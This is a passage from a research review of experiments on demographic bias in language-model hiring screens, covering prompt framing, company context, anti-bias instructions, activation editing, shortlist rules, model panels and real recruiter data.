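The experiments so far changed what the model judges. The evidence on changing only the wording is mixed. Vohra and Ravikiran found that rewording had no effect in hiring once they had corrected their sampling error. But *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* cites Gao and Kreiss (2025), who found that minor changes to a prompt often shifted or even reversed measured gender bias.

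Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, studied reversed questions. They compare a favourable version of each question with an unfavourable one and define *framing disparity* as the difference in measured bias:

framing disparity = bias with favourable wording − bias with unfavourable wording

A model that is equally biased under both wordings has a framing disparity of zero, so a disparity of zero doesn't show that the model is unbiased.

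The most relevant test by Lim and colleagues uses prompts that Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2023. Each prompt describes a person, including their age, race and gender, and ends with a yes-or-no question about a decision, such as whether to approve an insurance claim. Lim and colleagues kept the description and reversed the question, so that "Should the claim be approved?" became "Should the claim be rejected?" This made "no" the favourable answer instead of "yes".

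They measured bias as the average difference in the log-odds of a favourable answer between one group and a reference group (men for gender, White people for race). Zero means equal treatment, and a positive number means an advantage over the reference group. If a man has a 50% chance of a favourable answer, a score of 0.1 for women means that an otherwise identical woman has a chance of about 52.5%.

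| Model (billions of parameters) | Women, favourable wording | Women, unfavourable wording | Black people, favourable wording | Black people, unfavourable wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 0.06 | −0.18 | 0.21 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3) | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7) | 0.09 | −0.69 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14) | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
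| Gemma 3 (4) | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 (12) | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Mistral (7) | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

With favourable wording, all eight models gave an advantage to women and Black people. With unfavourable wording, three models disadvantaged women and one disadvantaged Black people. An auditor who asked only whether to approve people would have missed these reversals.

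There is some reason to doubt the largest score in the table, −0.69, which means that women had half the odds of a favourable answer that men had. With the same wording, the same model had scores of almost exactly zero for every other group in the study, including non-binary people. Log-odds also exaggerate differences between near-certain answers. A fall from 99.9% to 99% counts for more than a fall from 90% to 50%, so a few such cases could account for most of an average score.

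The test suggests that a hiring screen might behave differently when the employer asks whom to reject, but it doesn't show that this happens. The researchers ran each question only once and used another language model to write the reversed versions. In one pair printed in the paper, the reversed version also changes a fact about the person, replacing "good character references" with "poor" ones. All eight models are small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the decisions range from kidney transplants to security clearances.

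Lim and colleagues found larger effects with questions about stereotypes, which are further from hiring. In one benchmark, a short story doesn't reveal who did something, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The models' bias toward stereotyped answers was, on average, about twice as large with negative questions, such as "Who was acting irrationally?", as with positive ones, such as "Who was acting calm and reasonably?" In another benchmark, which uses loaded questions about groups, the positive wording produced more harmful answers. The researchers tested larger models, with 30 to 72 billion parameters, on these two benchmarks only. The differences generally persisted, though some of these models had little bias in either direction.

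The paper's proposed remedy, also called DeFrame, has the model reverse the question, write a guideline for answering both versions consistently, and then revise its first answer. This takes four requests instead of one. The method removed 92% of the framing disparity in the stereotype stories. It was less reliable in the yes-or-no decisions. For women, the disparity shrank in five models and grew in three, where it had been small to begin with.

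### Adding company details and a demand for the top 10%

Real hiring prompts usually include information about the employer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this information affects models' hiring decisions. They took more than 100 real résumés from IT workers, varied the names and pronouns on each to signal different races and genders, and asked models whether to interview the applicant. One version of the prompt had little context. The other named the company and included a description of its culture, taken from its careers page, for the model to take into account. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias.

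The table shows the results for race with Meta, the company that owns Facebook, as the employer, averaged over the four instructions. All the gaps favour Black applicants except the one marked.

| Model | Passed, little context | Gap in percentage points | Passed, Meta's details | Gap in percentage points | Impact ratio for White applicants, Meta's details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 2.0 | 40% | 11.6 | 0.75 |
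| Gemma 3 12B | 86% | 0.7 for White applicants | 53% | 10.3 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 1.1 | 68% | 8.9 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 0.5 | 49% | 8.4 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 1.1 | 59% | 6.6 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 0.5 | 83% | 3.8 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95% | 0.4 | 80% | 2.1 | 0.97 |

The company details also made every model stricter, and a given preference affects more people when the cut-off is closer to the middle of the pool. If scores follow a bell curve, the stricter cut-off alone would have widened Mistral's gap from 2.0 points to about 3.5. The other eight points suggest that the preference itself became stronger.

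The gaps for gender favoured women and were generally smaller. Details from General Motors and Palantir, a data analysis company, also led to gaps favouring Black and female applicants. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity on Meta's careers page were responsible, but removing them left gaps of a similar size, so the cause is unknown.

They also told some models to accept only applicants in roughly the top 10%. In this test, three models wrote a short explanation before each answer, and with Meta's details alone their racial gaps were between 0 and 4 points. The instruction raised the gaps to between 5 and 8 points. None of the models came close to accepting 10%, which isn't surprising, because a model that sees one applicant at a time can't compare that applicant with the others. GPT-4o accepted 20%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 47% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62%.

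For GPT-4o, the stricter standard can explain most of the change in the racial results. The racial gap in its acceptance rates grew only from 3.9 to 4.6 percentage points, but the share of applicants it accepted fell from 80% to 20%, so the impact ratio for White applicants fell from 0.95 to 0.79. The ratio for men fell to 0.67, well below the four-fifths threshold.

An employer could hardly have predicted these results. Mistral accepted about 65% of applicants when the prompt included General Motors' details and the 10% instruction, but only 40% when it included Meta's details and no such instruction. The study covers IT jobs, mostly lacks detailed job descriptions, and uses models from 2025 or earlier, so the gaps may differ in current screens.

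### The language of the job advertisement

Context can also work against women and non-White applicants. In their experiment on race, Kitahara and Yamaguchi wrote 20 pairs of job advertisements with identical titles. One version in each pair welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds, and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" and "polished professional style". With the second version, a randomly chosen White candidate would score higher than a randomly chosen non-White candidate about 82% to 88% of the time, counting ties as half.

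The gap for women was smaller. When advertisements stressed competitiveness and dominance, a man would outscore a woman about 65% of the time. In the main version of this test, the job titles changed along with the language (for example, from "Patient Care Coordinator" to "Regional Director"), so some of the effect could come from stereotypes about the jobs.

These results seem to contradict those of Karvonen and Marks, whose models favoured Black and female applicants whenever company details produced a gap, but the two studies used very different texts. Karvonen and Marks drew on careers pages, which companies write to attract people, whereas Kitahara and Yamaguchi wrote phrases to imitate exclusionary language. Asking for someone who will "mirror our long-standing enterprise culture" arguably adds a criterion, even if the question at the end of the prompt stays the same.

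The models and the signals of race also differed. Kitahara and Yamaguchi used models with only 3 to 8 billion parameters and stated each candidate's race or gender outright. They found that these labels were the main cause of the gaps, so the results may not carry over to résumés without them. They also asked the models how well a job suited a candidate, as a job board would when recommending vacancies, rather than how well the candidate suited the job, as an employer would when screening applicants.

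### Telling the model not to discriminate

Tamkin and colleagues found that telling the model to ignore race and gender worked well against bias in their short decision scenarios. Karvonen and Marks tested four such instructions, from a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on equal opportunity. One, a warning taken from Tamkin and colleagues, forbids discrimination both for and against disadvantaged groups. Gaps were small under nearly all the instructions when the model had little context, but appeared under all four when it was given details about Meta.

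No instruction was best for every model. Mistral's racial gap was smallest with the warning from Tamkin and colleagues, at 4 points, compared with 13 to 15 points with the other instructions. With the same warning, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of 11 points, nearly its largest under the four instructions.

The experiment can't show whether the instructions had any effect, because every prompt contained one and Meta's details were never tested without them. The instructions might have reduced a larger gap, or even contributed to the gap by drawing attention to race.

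*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* compares models' results with and without an instruction, written in Japanese, to disregard the applicant's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. With the instruction, the advantage for women fell from 0.16 points to 0.14, a change small enough to be due to chance. Llama 3.3 70B had a significant gap only with the instruction. The researchers tried only one instruction, and another might work better.

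By contrast, the instruction that Xu and colleagues used against self-preference clearly reduced it. But that bias was much larger to begin with, and even after the reduction it remained far larger than any of these gender or racial gaps.

Removing the name is more reliable. When the Japanese study's software replaced each name with a placeholder, the advantage for women almost disappeared, as it had to, because the male and female versions of each prompt became identical. The models still gave the two identical prompts different scores 17% of the time, even at the setting meant to prevent random variation. GPT-4o also refused to evaluate 42% of the résumés that contained the placeholder.

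Other résumé details can also suggest an applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks removed names and added one line to each résumé about membership of a college's alumni network. Some résumés listed Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, and others listed Georgetown or Emory. When the prompt included details about Meta, Mistral and Gemma 3 12B both favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges by an average of about 8 points. The colleges may also differ in perceived prestige, so race might not explain the whole gap.

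### Editing what the model represents internally

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the model's internal calculations. As a language model reads text, each of its layers turns every word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers have found that a concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in this space of numbers. If so, someone with access to the model can find the direction for race and remove the differences along it. The method has four steps:

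1. Run the model on invented texts about Black and White people, and calculate the average activation for each group at each layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that naturally variable numbers don't dominate, and scale the whole list to length 1. This gives a direction, *u*.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along *u*, and take the midpoint, *b*.
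4. When the model reads a real résumé, move every activation *v* along *u* until its position is *b*.

The last step uses this formula, where *v* · *u* is the activation's position along the direction:

new *v* = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

Suppose the average position is 3 for texts about Black people and 1 for texts about White people, so *b* is 2. An activation at 2.7 moves back by 0.7, and one at 1.2 moves forward by 0.8. Both end up at 2, so later layers receive the same value for both along this direction. The rest of each activation stays the same. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender together.

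With Meta's details, the edit cut Mistral's average racial gap from 11.6 points to 0.6 and Gemma 3 12B's from 10.3 to 0.2. It also nearly closed the gaps between colleges, although the researchers had found the direction using texts unrelated to colleges. This supports the view that the models had inferred race from the colleges.

The averages slightly understate the gaps in the individual results. Mistral's remaining racial gap ranged from 3.2 points in favour of White applicants to 1.8 points in favour of Black applicants, depending on the instruction, and these opposite gaps partly cancel out in the average. One of Gemma 3 12B's gender gaps was still 5.4 points.

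The edit can also change how strict a model is. Mistral accepted 34% of White and 46% of Black applicants before the edit, and about 33% of each afterwards. Gemma 3 12B accepted 48% of White and 59% of Black applicants before the edit, and 67% of each afterwards. Closing the gap cannot explain why both rates rose above 59%. Gemma's score on a general knowledge test also fell by 3.7 percentage points, while the other three models lost about 1 point or less.

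This edit requires access to a model's internals. An employer could edit an open-weight model itself, but would have to rely on the company running the model if it's hosted on that company's servers. Karvonen and Marks also didn't measure whether the edit made the models better or worse at identifying qualified applicants, which an employer would need to know before using an edited model.

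## Experiments that change how answers become a shortlist

After a model has judged the applicants, the employer still has to decide who goes forward. The employer can take the top scorers, count wins in pairwise comparisons, average several runs, or pass the answers to a second model. Researchers have tested these choices far less than names and wording, and for some of them there are still only calculations, not experiments.

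### Average scores as a guide to the shortlist

Cyberey and colleagues measured how poorly the gap in average scores predicts selection. They asked ten models whether invented applicants were a good fit for one of four jobs, and used the probability of a "yes" as the score. They drew pools of eight applicants, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, and selected the highest scorers. For every model, job and group, they calculated the gap in average scores relative to White men and the gap in selection rates.

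The correlation between the two gaps was only 0.13 when one applicant in eight went forward, and it stayed below 0.2 for shortlists of up to five. When the researchers used average gaps to rank the models by fairness, they often ranked more biased models above less biased ones.

Another measure, the rank-biserial correlation, did much better, with a correlation of 0.86 with the selection gap. To calculate it, one compares every applicant in one group with every applicant in the other:

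rank-biserial correlation = share of pairs in which group A's applicant scores higher − share in which group B's does

Suppose three men score 90, 88 and 32, and three women score 80, 70 and 60. Both groups average 70, so the average gap is zero. But the men at 90 and 88 each outscore all three women, and the man at 32 outscores none. Men win six of the nine man-woman pairs and women win three, a difference of 3/9, or 0.33, in favour of men. If the two highest scorers go forward, both are men.

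This measure uses only the order of the scores, not the distance between them. Picking the top scorers also depends only on order, so the high correlation is not very surprising. The measure can still mislead. If five of the six people in the example go forward, all three women pass but only two men do. The measure would also be zero in the earlier case where only the spread of scores differed, although a high cut-off favoured men. An auditor who knows the employer's cut-off can avoid these problems by simulating the shortlist.

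Average gaps were a good guide in the study's other task, grading essays, with a correlation of 0.89. The essay scores were less lopsided than the résumé scores, so the failure probably depends on how a particular model's scores are distributed. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier. Two later studies measured selection with newer models but did not repeat the comparison of bias measures. *Small Changes, Big Impact* used 18 models from 2025, and *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol.

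### Choosing in pairs or taking the top scorers

*Small Changes, Big Impact* used a language model to write a résumé for each of 100 real job advertisements in Singapore. The researchers made 40 more versions of each résumé by adding a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested the applicant was a Chinese, Malay, Indian or White man or woman. None of the 4,100 résumés had a name, and all 41 versions for a job listed the same qualifications.

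The models then judged these résumés in two ways. In the pairwise test, a model compared each version with the original, which lacked the extra section, and could declare a tie. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders and counted a tie as half a win. In the scoring test, a model rated each résumé on its own from 1 to 100, and the researchers recorded how often each group reached the highest score for a job.

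They set an ideal result for each test. In the pairwise test it is a win rate of 50%, since the extra section should make no difference. In the scoring test it is a top-score rate of 100%, because all 41 résumés should get the same score and tie for first place. The deviation from the ideal runs from 0 to 1:

pairwise deviation = |average win rate − 0.5| / 0.5

scoring deviation = 1 − average top-score rate

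| Average over 18 models | Pairs | Pairs, with explanation | Scores | Scores, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation from the ideal | 0.201 | 0.222 | 0.702 | 0.759 |
| Gap between best and worst group | 0.065 | 0.072 | 0.063 | 0.072 |

The scoring ideal is much harder to reach than the pairwise one, so the scoring test's deviation, though more than three times as large, doesn't mean that scoring was three times as biased. The pairwise deviation of 0.201 corresponds to a win rate of about 60%, and the scoring deviation of 0.702 to a top-score rate of about 30%. If one résumé gets 86 and the other 40 get 85, those 40 all miss the top score by one point. In a pairwise test, a model that rated the résumés this similarly could call nearly every pair a tie and come close to the ideal.

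The two figures also measure different things, because the pairwise figure depends on whether an extra section helps and the scoring figure on whether 41 separate ratings agree exactly. Neither requires a gap between groups. If every group won 60% of its comparisons, or reached the top score for 30% of jobs, the deviations from the ideals would be as large as they are now.

The gap was about six percentage points in both tests. For an employer who interviewed only the top scorers, the ratio of the lowest group's top-score rate to the highest group's also matters, because the same gap makes more difference when few people pass. Mistral Small 3.2 had an average top-score rate of 67% and a gap of 8.5 points, so its ratio was about 0.88. Qwen3-8B had a gap of only 3.6 points, but its average rate was 11%, so its ratio was roughly 0.7.

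Versions suggesting a Chinese man ranked highest on average in both tests. Indian applicants did worst in the pairwise test and Malay women in the scoring test. Men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups when the models gave scores, but in the pairwise test, Malay and Indian women ranked above men of the same ethnicity. These are average ranks, which can make small differences look large.

The scoring prompt told the models to use the full range and be precise, which might have created differences between equal applicants. The researchers repeated the test on four models without this instruction, and again with an instruction to give identical candidates identical scores. The average gap barely changed, falling from 0.067 to 0.064 in the first repeat and 0.061 in the second.

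### Which details revealed ethnicity and gender

The models could usually identify which group a résumé was meant to suggest. With the full section, Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 score of 0.97 for ethnicity and 0.98 for gender, where 1 means every classification is correct. Languages accounted for almost all of the ethnicity result, since the score was 0.13 without any of the added details and stayed near 0.97 as long as the languages remained.

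Gender was harder to hide by deleting one line. Languages alone gave a score of 0.47, no better than adding no details. Activities raised it to 0.77, volunteering to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98.

In another test, four models compared résumés that differed from the original only in a line listing languages. The version suggesting a Chinese applicant won most often with all four. The gap between groups ranged from less than 1 percentage point with Mistral Small 3.2 to 13 points with GPT-5 mini.

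With GPT-5 mini, the Chinese version beat the original 89% of the time, and the least successful group's version won about 76% of the time. Most of the advantage over a 50% win rate therefore came from having the extra line at all, much as Chen and Xiao found that a neutral activities section helped an applicant. The researchers excluded jobs that required a particular language, but Mandarin could still be useful in many Singapore jobs, so the preference for it may partly reflect its value as a skill.

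### Asking for an explanation

The researchers tested whether requiring an explanation makes a model's judgments more careful. They asked for two or three sentences of explanation before each verdict or score, and both the deviation and the gap between groups rose slightly in both tests, as the table shows.

These increases are too small and uneven to establish that explanations make bias worse. Bias fell in some models and rose in others, and none of the four tests for a consistent direction was significant. The results are still evidence against relying on explanations to reduce bias. They don't show what happens when a model reasons at length before answering. Vohra and Ravikiran found that turning on reasoning reduced a small racial gap in ratings, but they tried it with only two models.

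### When one model's summary feeds another's score

In some screens, a model summarises each résumé and a recruiter or second model reads the summary. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, tested this with nearly a million summaries of invented résumés, with each résumé appearing under eight names that signalled different races and genders. Every summary had three factual sentences and one that evaluated how well the applicant suited the job.

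Changing the applicant's name had little effect on the factual sentences. It usually had little effect on the evaluative sentence too, but occasionally the effect was large. For example, for the same applicant for a chief executive job, Llama 3.1 wrote of "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and of "staff management" under a Black man's. The second phrase presents managing staff as something the applicant has already done.

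Two models then acted as judges and rated each applicant's fit from 1 to 10. They read either the original résumé, the evaluative sentence alone or the full summary. The researchers counted how many of the eight versions reached a given cut-off, *k*, and calculated how often swapping one name for another would change the result:

flip rate = *k*(8 − *k*) / 28

If six versions pass and two fail, 12 of the 28 possible pairs of names have different results, a flip rate of 43%. The table gives the average flip rates at a cut-off of 6, with summaries written by Gemma.

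| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Evaluative sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the judges read résumés, they consistently scored some groups higher than others. When they were given only the evaluative sentence, those differences almost vanished, but the flip rate rose. An audit of group averages would miss those flips.

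The group gap may be missing because the summaries almost never included the applicant's name, which left the second model much less to respond to. The higher flip rate is less worrying because few employers would show a judge only one sentence. With full summaries, one judge's flip rate was slightly lower than with résumés, and the other's was slightly higher.

Much of the instability also had little to do with names. When a new name caused an unusually large change in the evaluative sentence, running the same name again also did so in 72% to 88% of cases. Nghiem and colleagues suggest that employers could run each résumé twice and send those with very different results to a person. This check doesn't require knowing anyone's race or gender, but it would miss a consistently biased model.

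The choice of which résumés to summarise may also matter more than the summaries themselves. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) examines a system that retrieves the résumés closest to a job advertisement and then summarises them. Most of the bias came from retrieval, which selected groups unevenly in up to 55% of cases. Changes unrelated to race or gender sometimes affected the results as much as demographic changes did.

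### Circular preferences

Pairwise choices don't always produce a ranking. A model may pick Ana over Ben, Ben over Carla, and Carla over Ana. Each has one win, so the employer needs some other rule to decide who comes first.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, studied such circles in two other settings, housing for homeless people and emergency triage. They counted circles from the number of comparisons each person won. In any group of three without a circle, exactly one person beats both of the others. Someone with *w* wins does this in *w*(*w* − 1)/2 groups. Adding these up for everyone gives the number of groups without a circle, and subtracting that from the total number of groups gives the number of circles.

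Suppose five applicants have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins. Of the ten possible groups of three, seven have a clear winner (3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0), so three are circular. Five applicants can produce at most five circular groups. The *coefficient of consistency* is therefore 1 − 3/5, or 0.4, where 1 would mean no circular groups.

A model can be consistent within one run and still rank applicants differently on the next. Among three small models, Llama had the fewest circles in all four datasets, but Qwen's rankings agreed most between runs. More comparisons made the rankings more stable but didn't make circles less common. Comparing every applicant with every other would mean 19,900 pairs for 200 applicants, and the researchers used a random 40% of pairs for their full rankings.

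None of this measures a gap between groups. As Pokharel and colleagues point out, a judge can be consistently biased. A model that always ranked men above women and ranked people consistently within each gender would produce no circles. Circles could affect groups differently in hiring if the rule for resolving them favoured, for example, whoever applied first, but no experiment seems to have tested this.

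### Averaged runs, weighted rubrics and ties

Ul Haq and colleagues come closest to testing a realistic scoring system with current models. They used the models to assess 572 résumés in 11 occupations on seven criteria, including required skills, experience and education. A fixed formula turned the seven answers into a weighted score from 0 to 100, and the five highest scorers in each occupation made the shortlist.

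Besides the two GPT models, the researchers tested two "decision models", JEV and Laya, which give probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. They scored the unchanged résumés seven times, averaged the scores, and checked how much each run's shortlist differed from the one based on the average scores. Separately, they added a name or a stated gender, ethnicity or origin to one résumé at a time and checked whether people on the shortlist lost their places.

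| Model | Typical variation in one résumé's score (points) | Shortlist places that differed between a single run and the average | Shortlisted people who lost their place after a demographic change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.1 | 29.6% | 24.5% to 50.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.4 | 18.3% | 3.7% to 14.8% |
| JEV | 0.5 | 2.9% | 0% to 8.2% |
| Laya | 0 | 0% | 11.8% to 23.5% |

Rerunning the GPT models on the same résumés changed the shortlist about as much as, or more than, changing the demographic information did. Neither model had a statistically significant gap in scores or ranks between groups. An auditor who ran GPT-6 Luna once and saw a third of the shortlist change after adding names could easily mistake random variation for bias.

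The opposite mistake is possible with Laya. It gives the same answers every time, so any lost place must come from the added text. But adding a man's name or a White name also lowered an applicant's rank, so most of the effect came from adding any text rather than from the group the text suggested. The percentages are also imprecise because 11 shortlists of five contain only 55 people.

Averaging seven runs would make the GPT shortlists less random. If the runs are independent, GPT-6 Luna's average would vary by about 1.6 points, compared with 4.1 for a single run. But the study used the averaged shortlist only as a reference and didn't test whether averaging changes the gap between groups.

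By the earlier formula, averaging would increase GPT-6 Luna's standardised gap by at most about 3%, because its runs agreed closely (0.94 on a measure comparable to the correlation between runs). Its shortlists still varied a lot because many of the best applicants had similar scores.

Ties at the cut-off made this worse. The GPT models chose one level for each criterion, so many applicants ended up with the same total, while the decision models' probabilities gave finer scores. *Can AI Judge You?* also found that scores out of 100 changed more than coarser ratings or yes-or-no answers when researchers added or removed three qualifications. Finer scores should therefore leave fewer ties, though they may also let trivial differences change the results.

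When candidates tied for the last places, Ul Haq and colleagues divided those places equally among them, which on average gives the same result as drawing lots. They didn't compare this with other ways of breaking ties, and every model used the same weights. Evidence on how different weights or tie-breaking rules affect groups still comes only from arithmetic and simulation.

### Panels of several models

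An employer could also ask several models and combine their answers. This helps most when the models make different mistakes. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) found limited agreement between models judging the same résumés, and GPT-5.1 gave higher scores on average than GPT-5.2. If applicants must pass every model, the strictest model will have the most influence.

Models that give different scores can still make correlated errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and compared some of the ratings with human ones. Errors from two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Averaging ten such models would reduce the typical error by only 17%, compared with 68% if their errors were independent. The correlation was higher for more accurate models, so a panel of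 the best models may be less diverse than it looks. Some of these shared errors could be quirks of the human ratings, since judging a résumé is subjective.

Averaging across a panel of models, like averaging repeated runs, cannot remove a preference that all the models share. Wang and colleagues, for example, found a preference for women in all 20 aligned models they tested. Preferences that vary between models, such as those about disability in the same study, could partly cancel out. The vote that Xu and colleagues tested reduced a preference for AI-written summaries, but no study seems to have directly tested whether a panel narrows racial or gender gaps in hiring.

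### When the same people are rejected everywhere

Models that rank applicants similarly can also leave the same people without an interview at every employer they try. Suppose 20 firms are filling similar jobs and each interviews a quarter of the same pool. If each firm chooses independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants get no interview, compared with 75% if all the firms use the same ranking.

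Kim and colleagues simulated the case in between, in which each firm used one of the study's 20 models, picked at random. About 20% of applicants still got no interview from any of the 20 firms. Some of these applicants may have been poor candidates for the job, so this figure does not measure unfair rejection.

The same number of people can get jobs even when fewer get interviews. In a second simulation, 30 firms each hired one person from 60 applicants. When all the firms used the same model, applicants who received offers had more to choose from, so they got jobs they liked better. With a shared model, sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to be hired, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random. A shared model may therefore be better for people who can't send many applications. The firms did worst when they all used the same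 randomly chosen model, which was less likely to find the best applicants.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company that scored applicants on online games. The software rejected 42% of applications for the average position. If decisions were independent at that rate, about 3% of people who applied to four positions and about 0.02% of those who applied to ten would be rejected from all of them. The actual figures were 10% and 4%. They were also significantly higher than the researchers' own baseline, which accounts for each position's rejection rate.

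For comparison, they checked the applications that Kline and colleagues had sent from invented applicants to large US companies, and found no more repeated rejection than chance would produce. They take this as a sign that the excess comes from relying on one vendor. But Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ. Any screen that measured a real ability would reject some people repeatedly, even if every employer had its own vendor. The pymetrics system also reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad performance could count many times.

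When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, every applicant passed at least 52 of them. In a more realistic simulation, people had to apply to 25 positions to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

Unlike the other two analyses of repeated rejection, *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compares groups. The researchers had ten language models choose between two invented applicants for the same job, 20 times for each pair, and changed one applicant's name and graduation date to signal race, gender and age. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine models chose that person less than half the time.

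This happened to 5.6% of applicants before alignment training and 17.3% afterwards. Most of the increase seems to come from better agreement about qualifications, which explained 16.5% of the variation in choices after training, up from 9.3%. Race, gender and age together explained only about 1.6%.

Age still made a clear difference after training. The models excluded 20.1% of applicants aged 45 to 58, compared with 14.5% of those aged 22 to 35. Across all combinations of race, gender and age, the exclusion rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%. These are open-weight models of moderate size, and they saw short profiles rather than full résumés.

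On the same figures, a very lenient panel that advances anyone favoured by at least two of the ten models would pass about 80% of the older applicants and 86% of the younger ones, an impact ratio of 0.93. A stricter panel could have a lower ratio.

Kline and colleagues found that human employers differ in how much they discriminate, so an applicant rejected by one company may get more equal treatment at another. If most employers used models with the same preference for younger people, an older applicant would have less to gain from applying elsewhere.

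## Evidence from real applicants and from recruiters who see the scores

Real applicants differ in ways that invented ones usually don't. Men and women who apply to the same company may have different experience and want different jobs. Some applicants don't state their race or gender, so they are missing from any comparison between groups. And the recruiter who receives a model's scores may ignore them or follow them too closely.

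Men and women can pass at different rates overall just because they apply for different jobs. Suppose a model passes 80% of the applicants for one job and 40% for another, with the same rates for men and women. If 75 of 100 men apply for the first job and 75 of 100 women apply for the second, with the rest applying for the other job, 70 men and 50 women pass. The impact ratio is 0.71 for the company as a whole but 1.0 for each job.

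### General models and a purpose-built score

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared nine general language models with Match Score, a model trained on hiring data. All four researchers work for Eightfold, which owns Match Score, so they had a commercial interest in the result.

The researchers used about 10,000 real pairs of applicants and jobs from 2023 and 2024. Software removed names and contact details from the résumés, and each model rated how well the applicant fitted the job. The researchers then compared groups using the race and gender that applicants had reported, which the models never saw.

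| Model | Lowest impact ratio by race | Lowest by race and gender combined | Chance that a successful applicant outscores an unsuccessful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.957 | 0.906 | 85% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.809 | 0.620 | 75% |
| o4-mini | 0.786 | 0.714 | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 0.774 | 0.773 | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.718 | 0.603 | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.684 | 0.624 | 77% |

DeepSeek R1 was the only general model above 0.8 on race, but its margin of error was 0.04, so even that result is uncertain. None of the nine reached 0.8 on race and gender combined.

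These ratios compare *scoring rates*, not hiring rates. A group's scoring rate is the share of its applicants who score at or above the model's median. An applicant who scored above the median may not have been interviewed, and the paper doesn't report how many people from each group were.

The cut-off is also much more lenient than in many real screens. GPT-4o passed about 68% of applicants, because many of them had exactly the median score. White applicants passed at 0.89 times the rate of Asian applicants, who did best. If the scores follow a bell curve, passing only the top 10% would lower that ratio to about 0.65. Match Score's gender gap would also grow, with the ratio for men falling from 0.93 to about 0.82.

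GPT-4o's largest racial gap in pass rates was between Asian applicants, at 77%, and Native American or Alaska Native applicants, at 59%. It passed 69% of White and 66% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.96, so the low ratios for race don't mainly reflect a preference for White over Black applicants. When many groups are compared, the lowest ratio also tends to be low partly by chance, especially if some groups are small.

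Anzenberg and colleagues attribute the gaps to bias within the language models, but their data can't establish that. The groups may have had different qualifications or applied for different jobs, and they acknowledge that they couldn't account for who chose to apply. Still, Match Score had much smaller gaps with the same applicants, so a large gap was not inevitable.

Match Score's advantage in accuracy is harder to interpret. An applicant counted as successful if the employer invited them to an on-site interview, made them an offer or hired them. If employers saw Match Score when they made those decisions, a high score could have helped cause the success it appeared to predict. Accuracy here also measures how well the score predicts employers' choices, not how well it predicts job performance.

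A comparison by race leaves out applicants who didn't state their race, and their pass rates can differ. Match Score passed at least 62.4% of the men in every racial group but only 59.9% of men overall, so the men who didn't state their race must have passed less often than the others.

### Recruiters with and without a recommended list

Evidence on what recruiters do with a model's recommendations comes from Jobindex, a Danish job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, a model has first shown them 100 recommended candidates for each vacancy, and they can check or skip these candidates. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. For each selection method, they divided women's chance of being selected by men's.

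| Method of selection | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The model's top recommendations, with no recruiter | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the list and then searched | 0.85 |
| Only the people they contacted from the list | 0.79 |
| Only the people they found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the model together produced the fairest result. The evidence that recruiters improved on the model's list is fairly good, because both figures concern recommendations for real vacancies. The evidence that seeing the list improved the recruiters' own choices is weaker. Recruiters decided when to check the list, often based on the industry or how hard the vacancy seemed to fill, so the vacancies where they checked it differed from those where they didn't.

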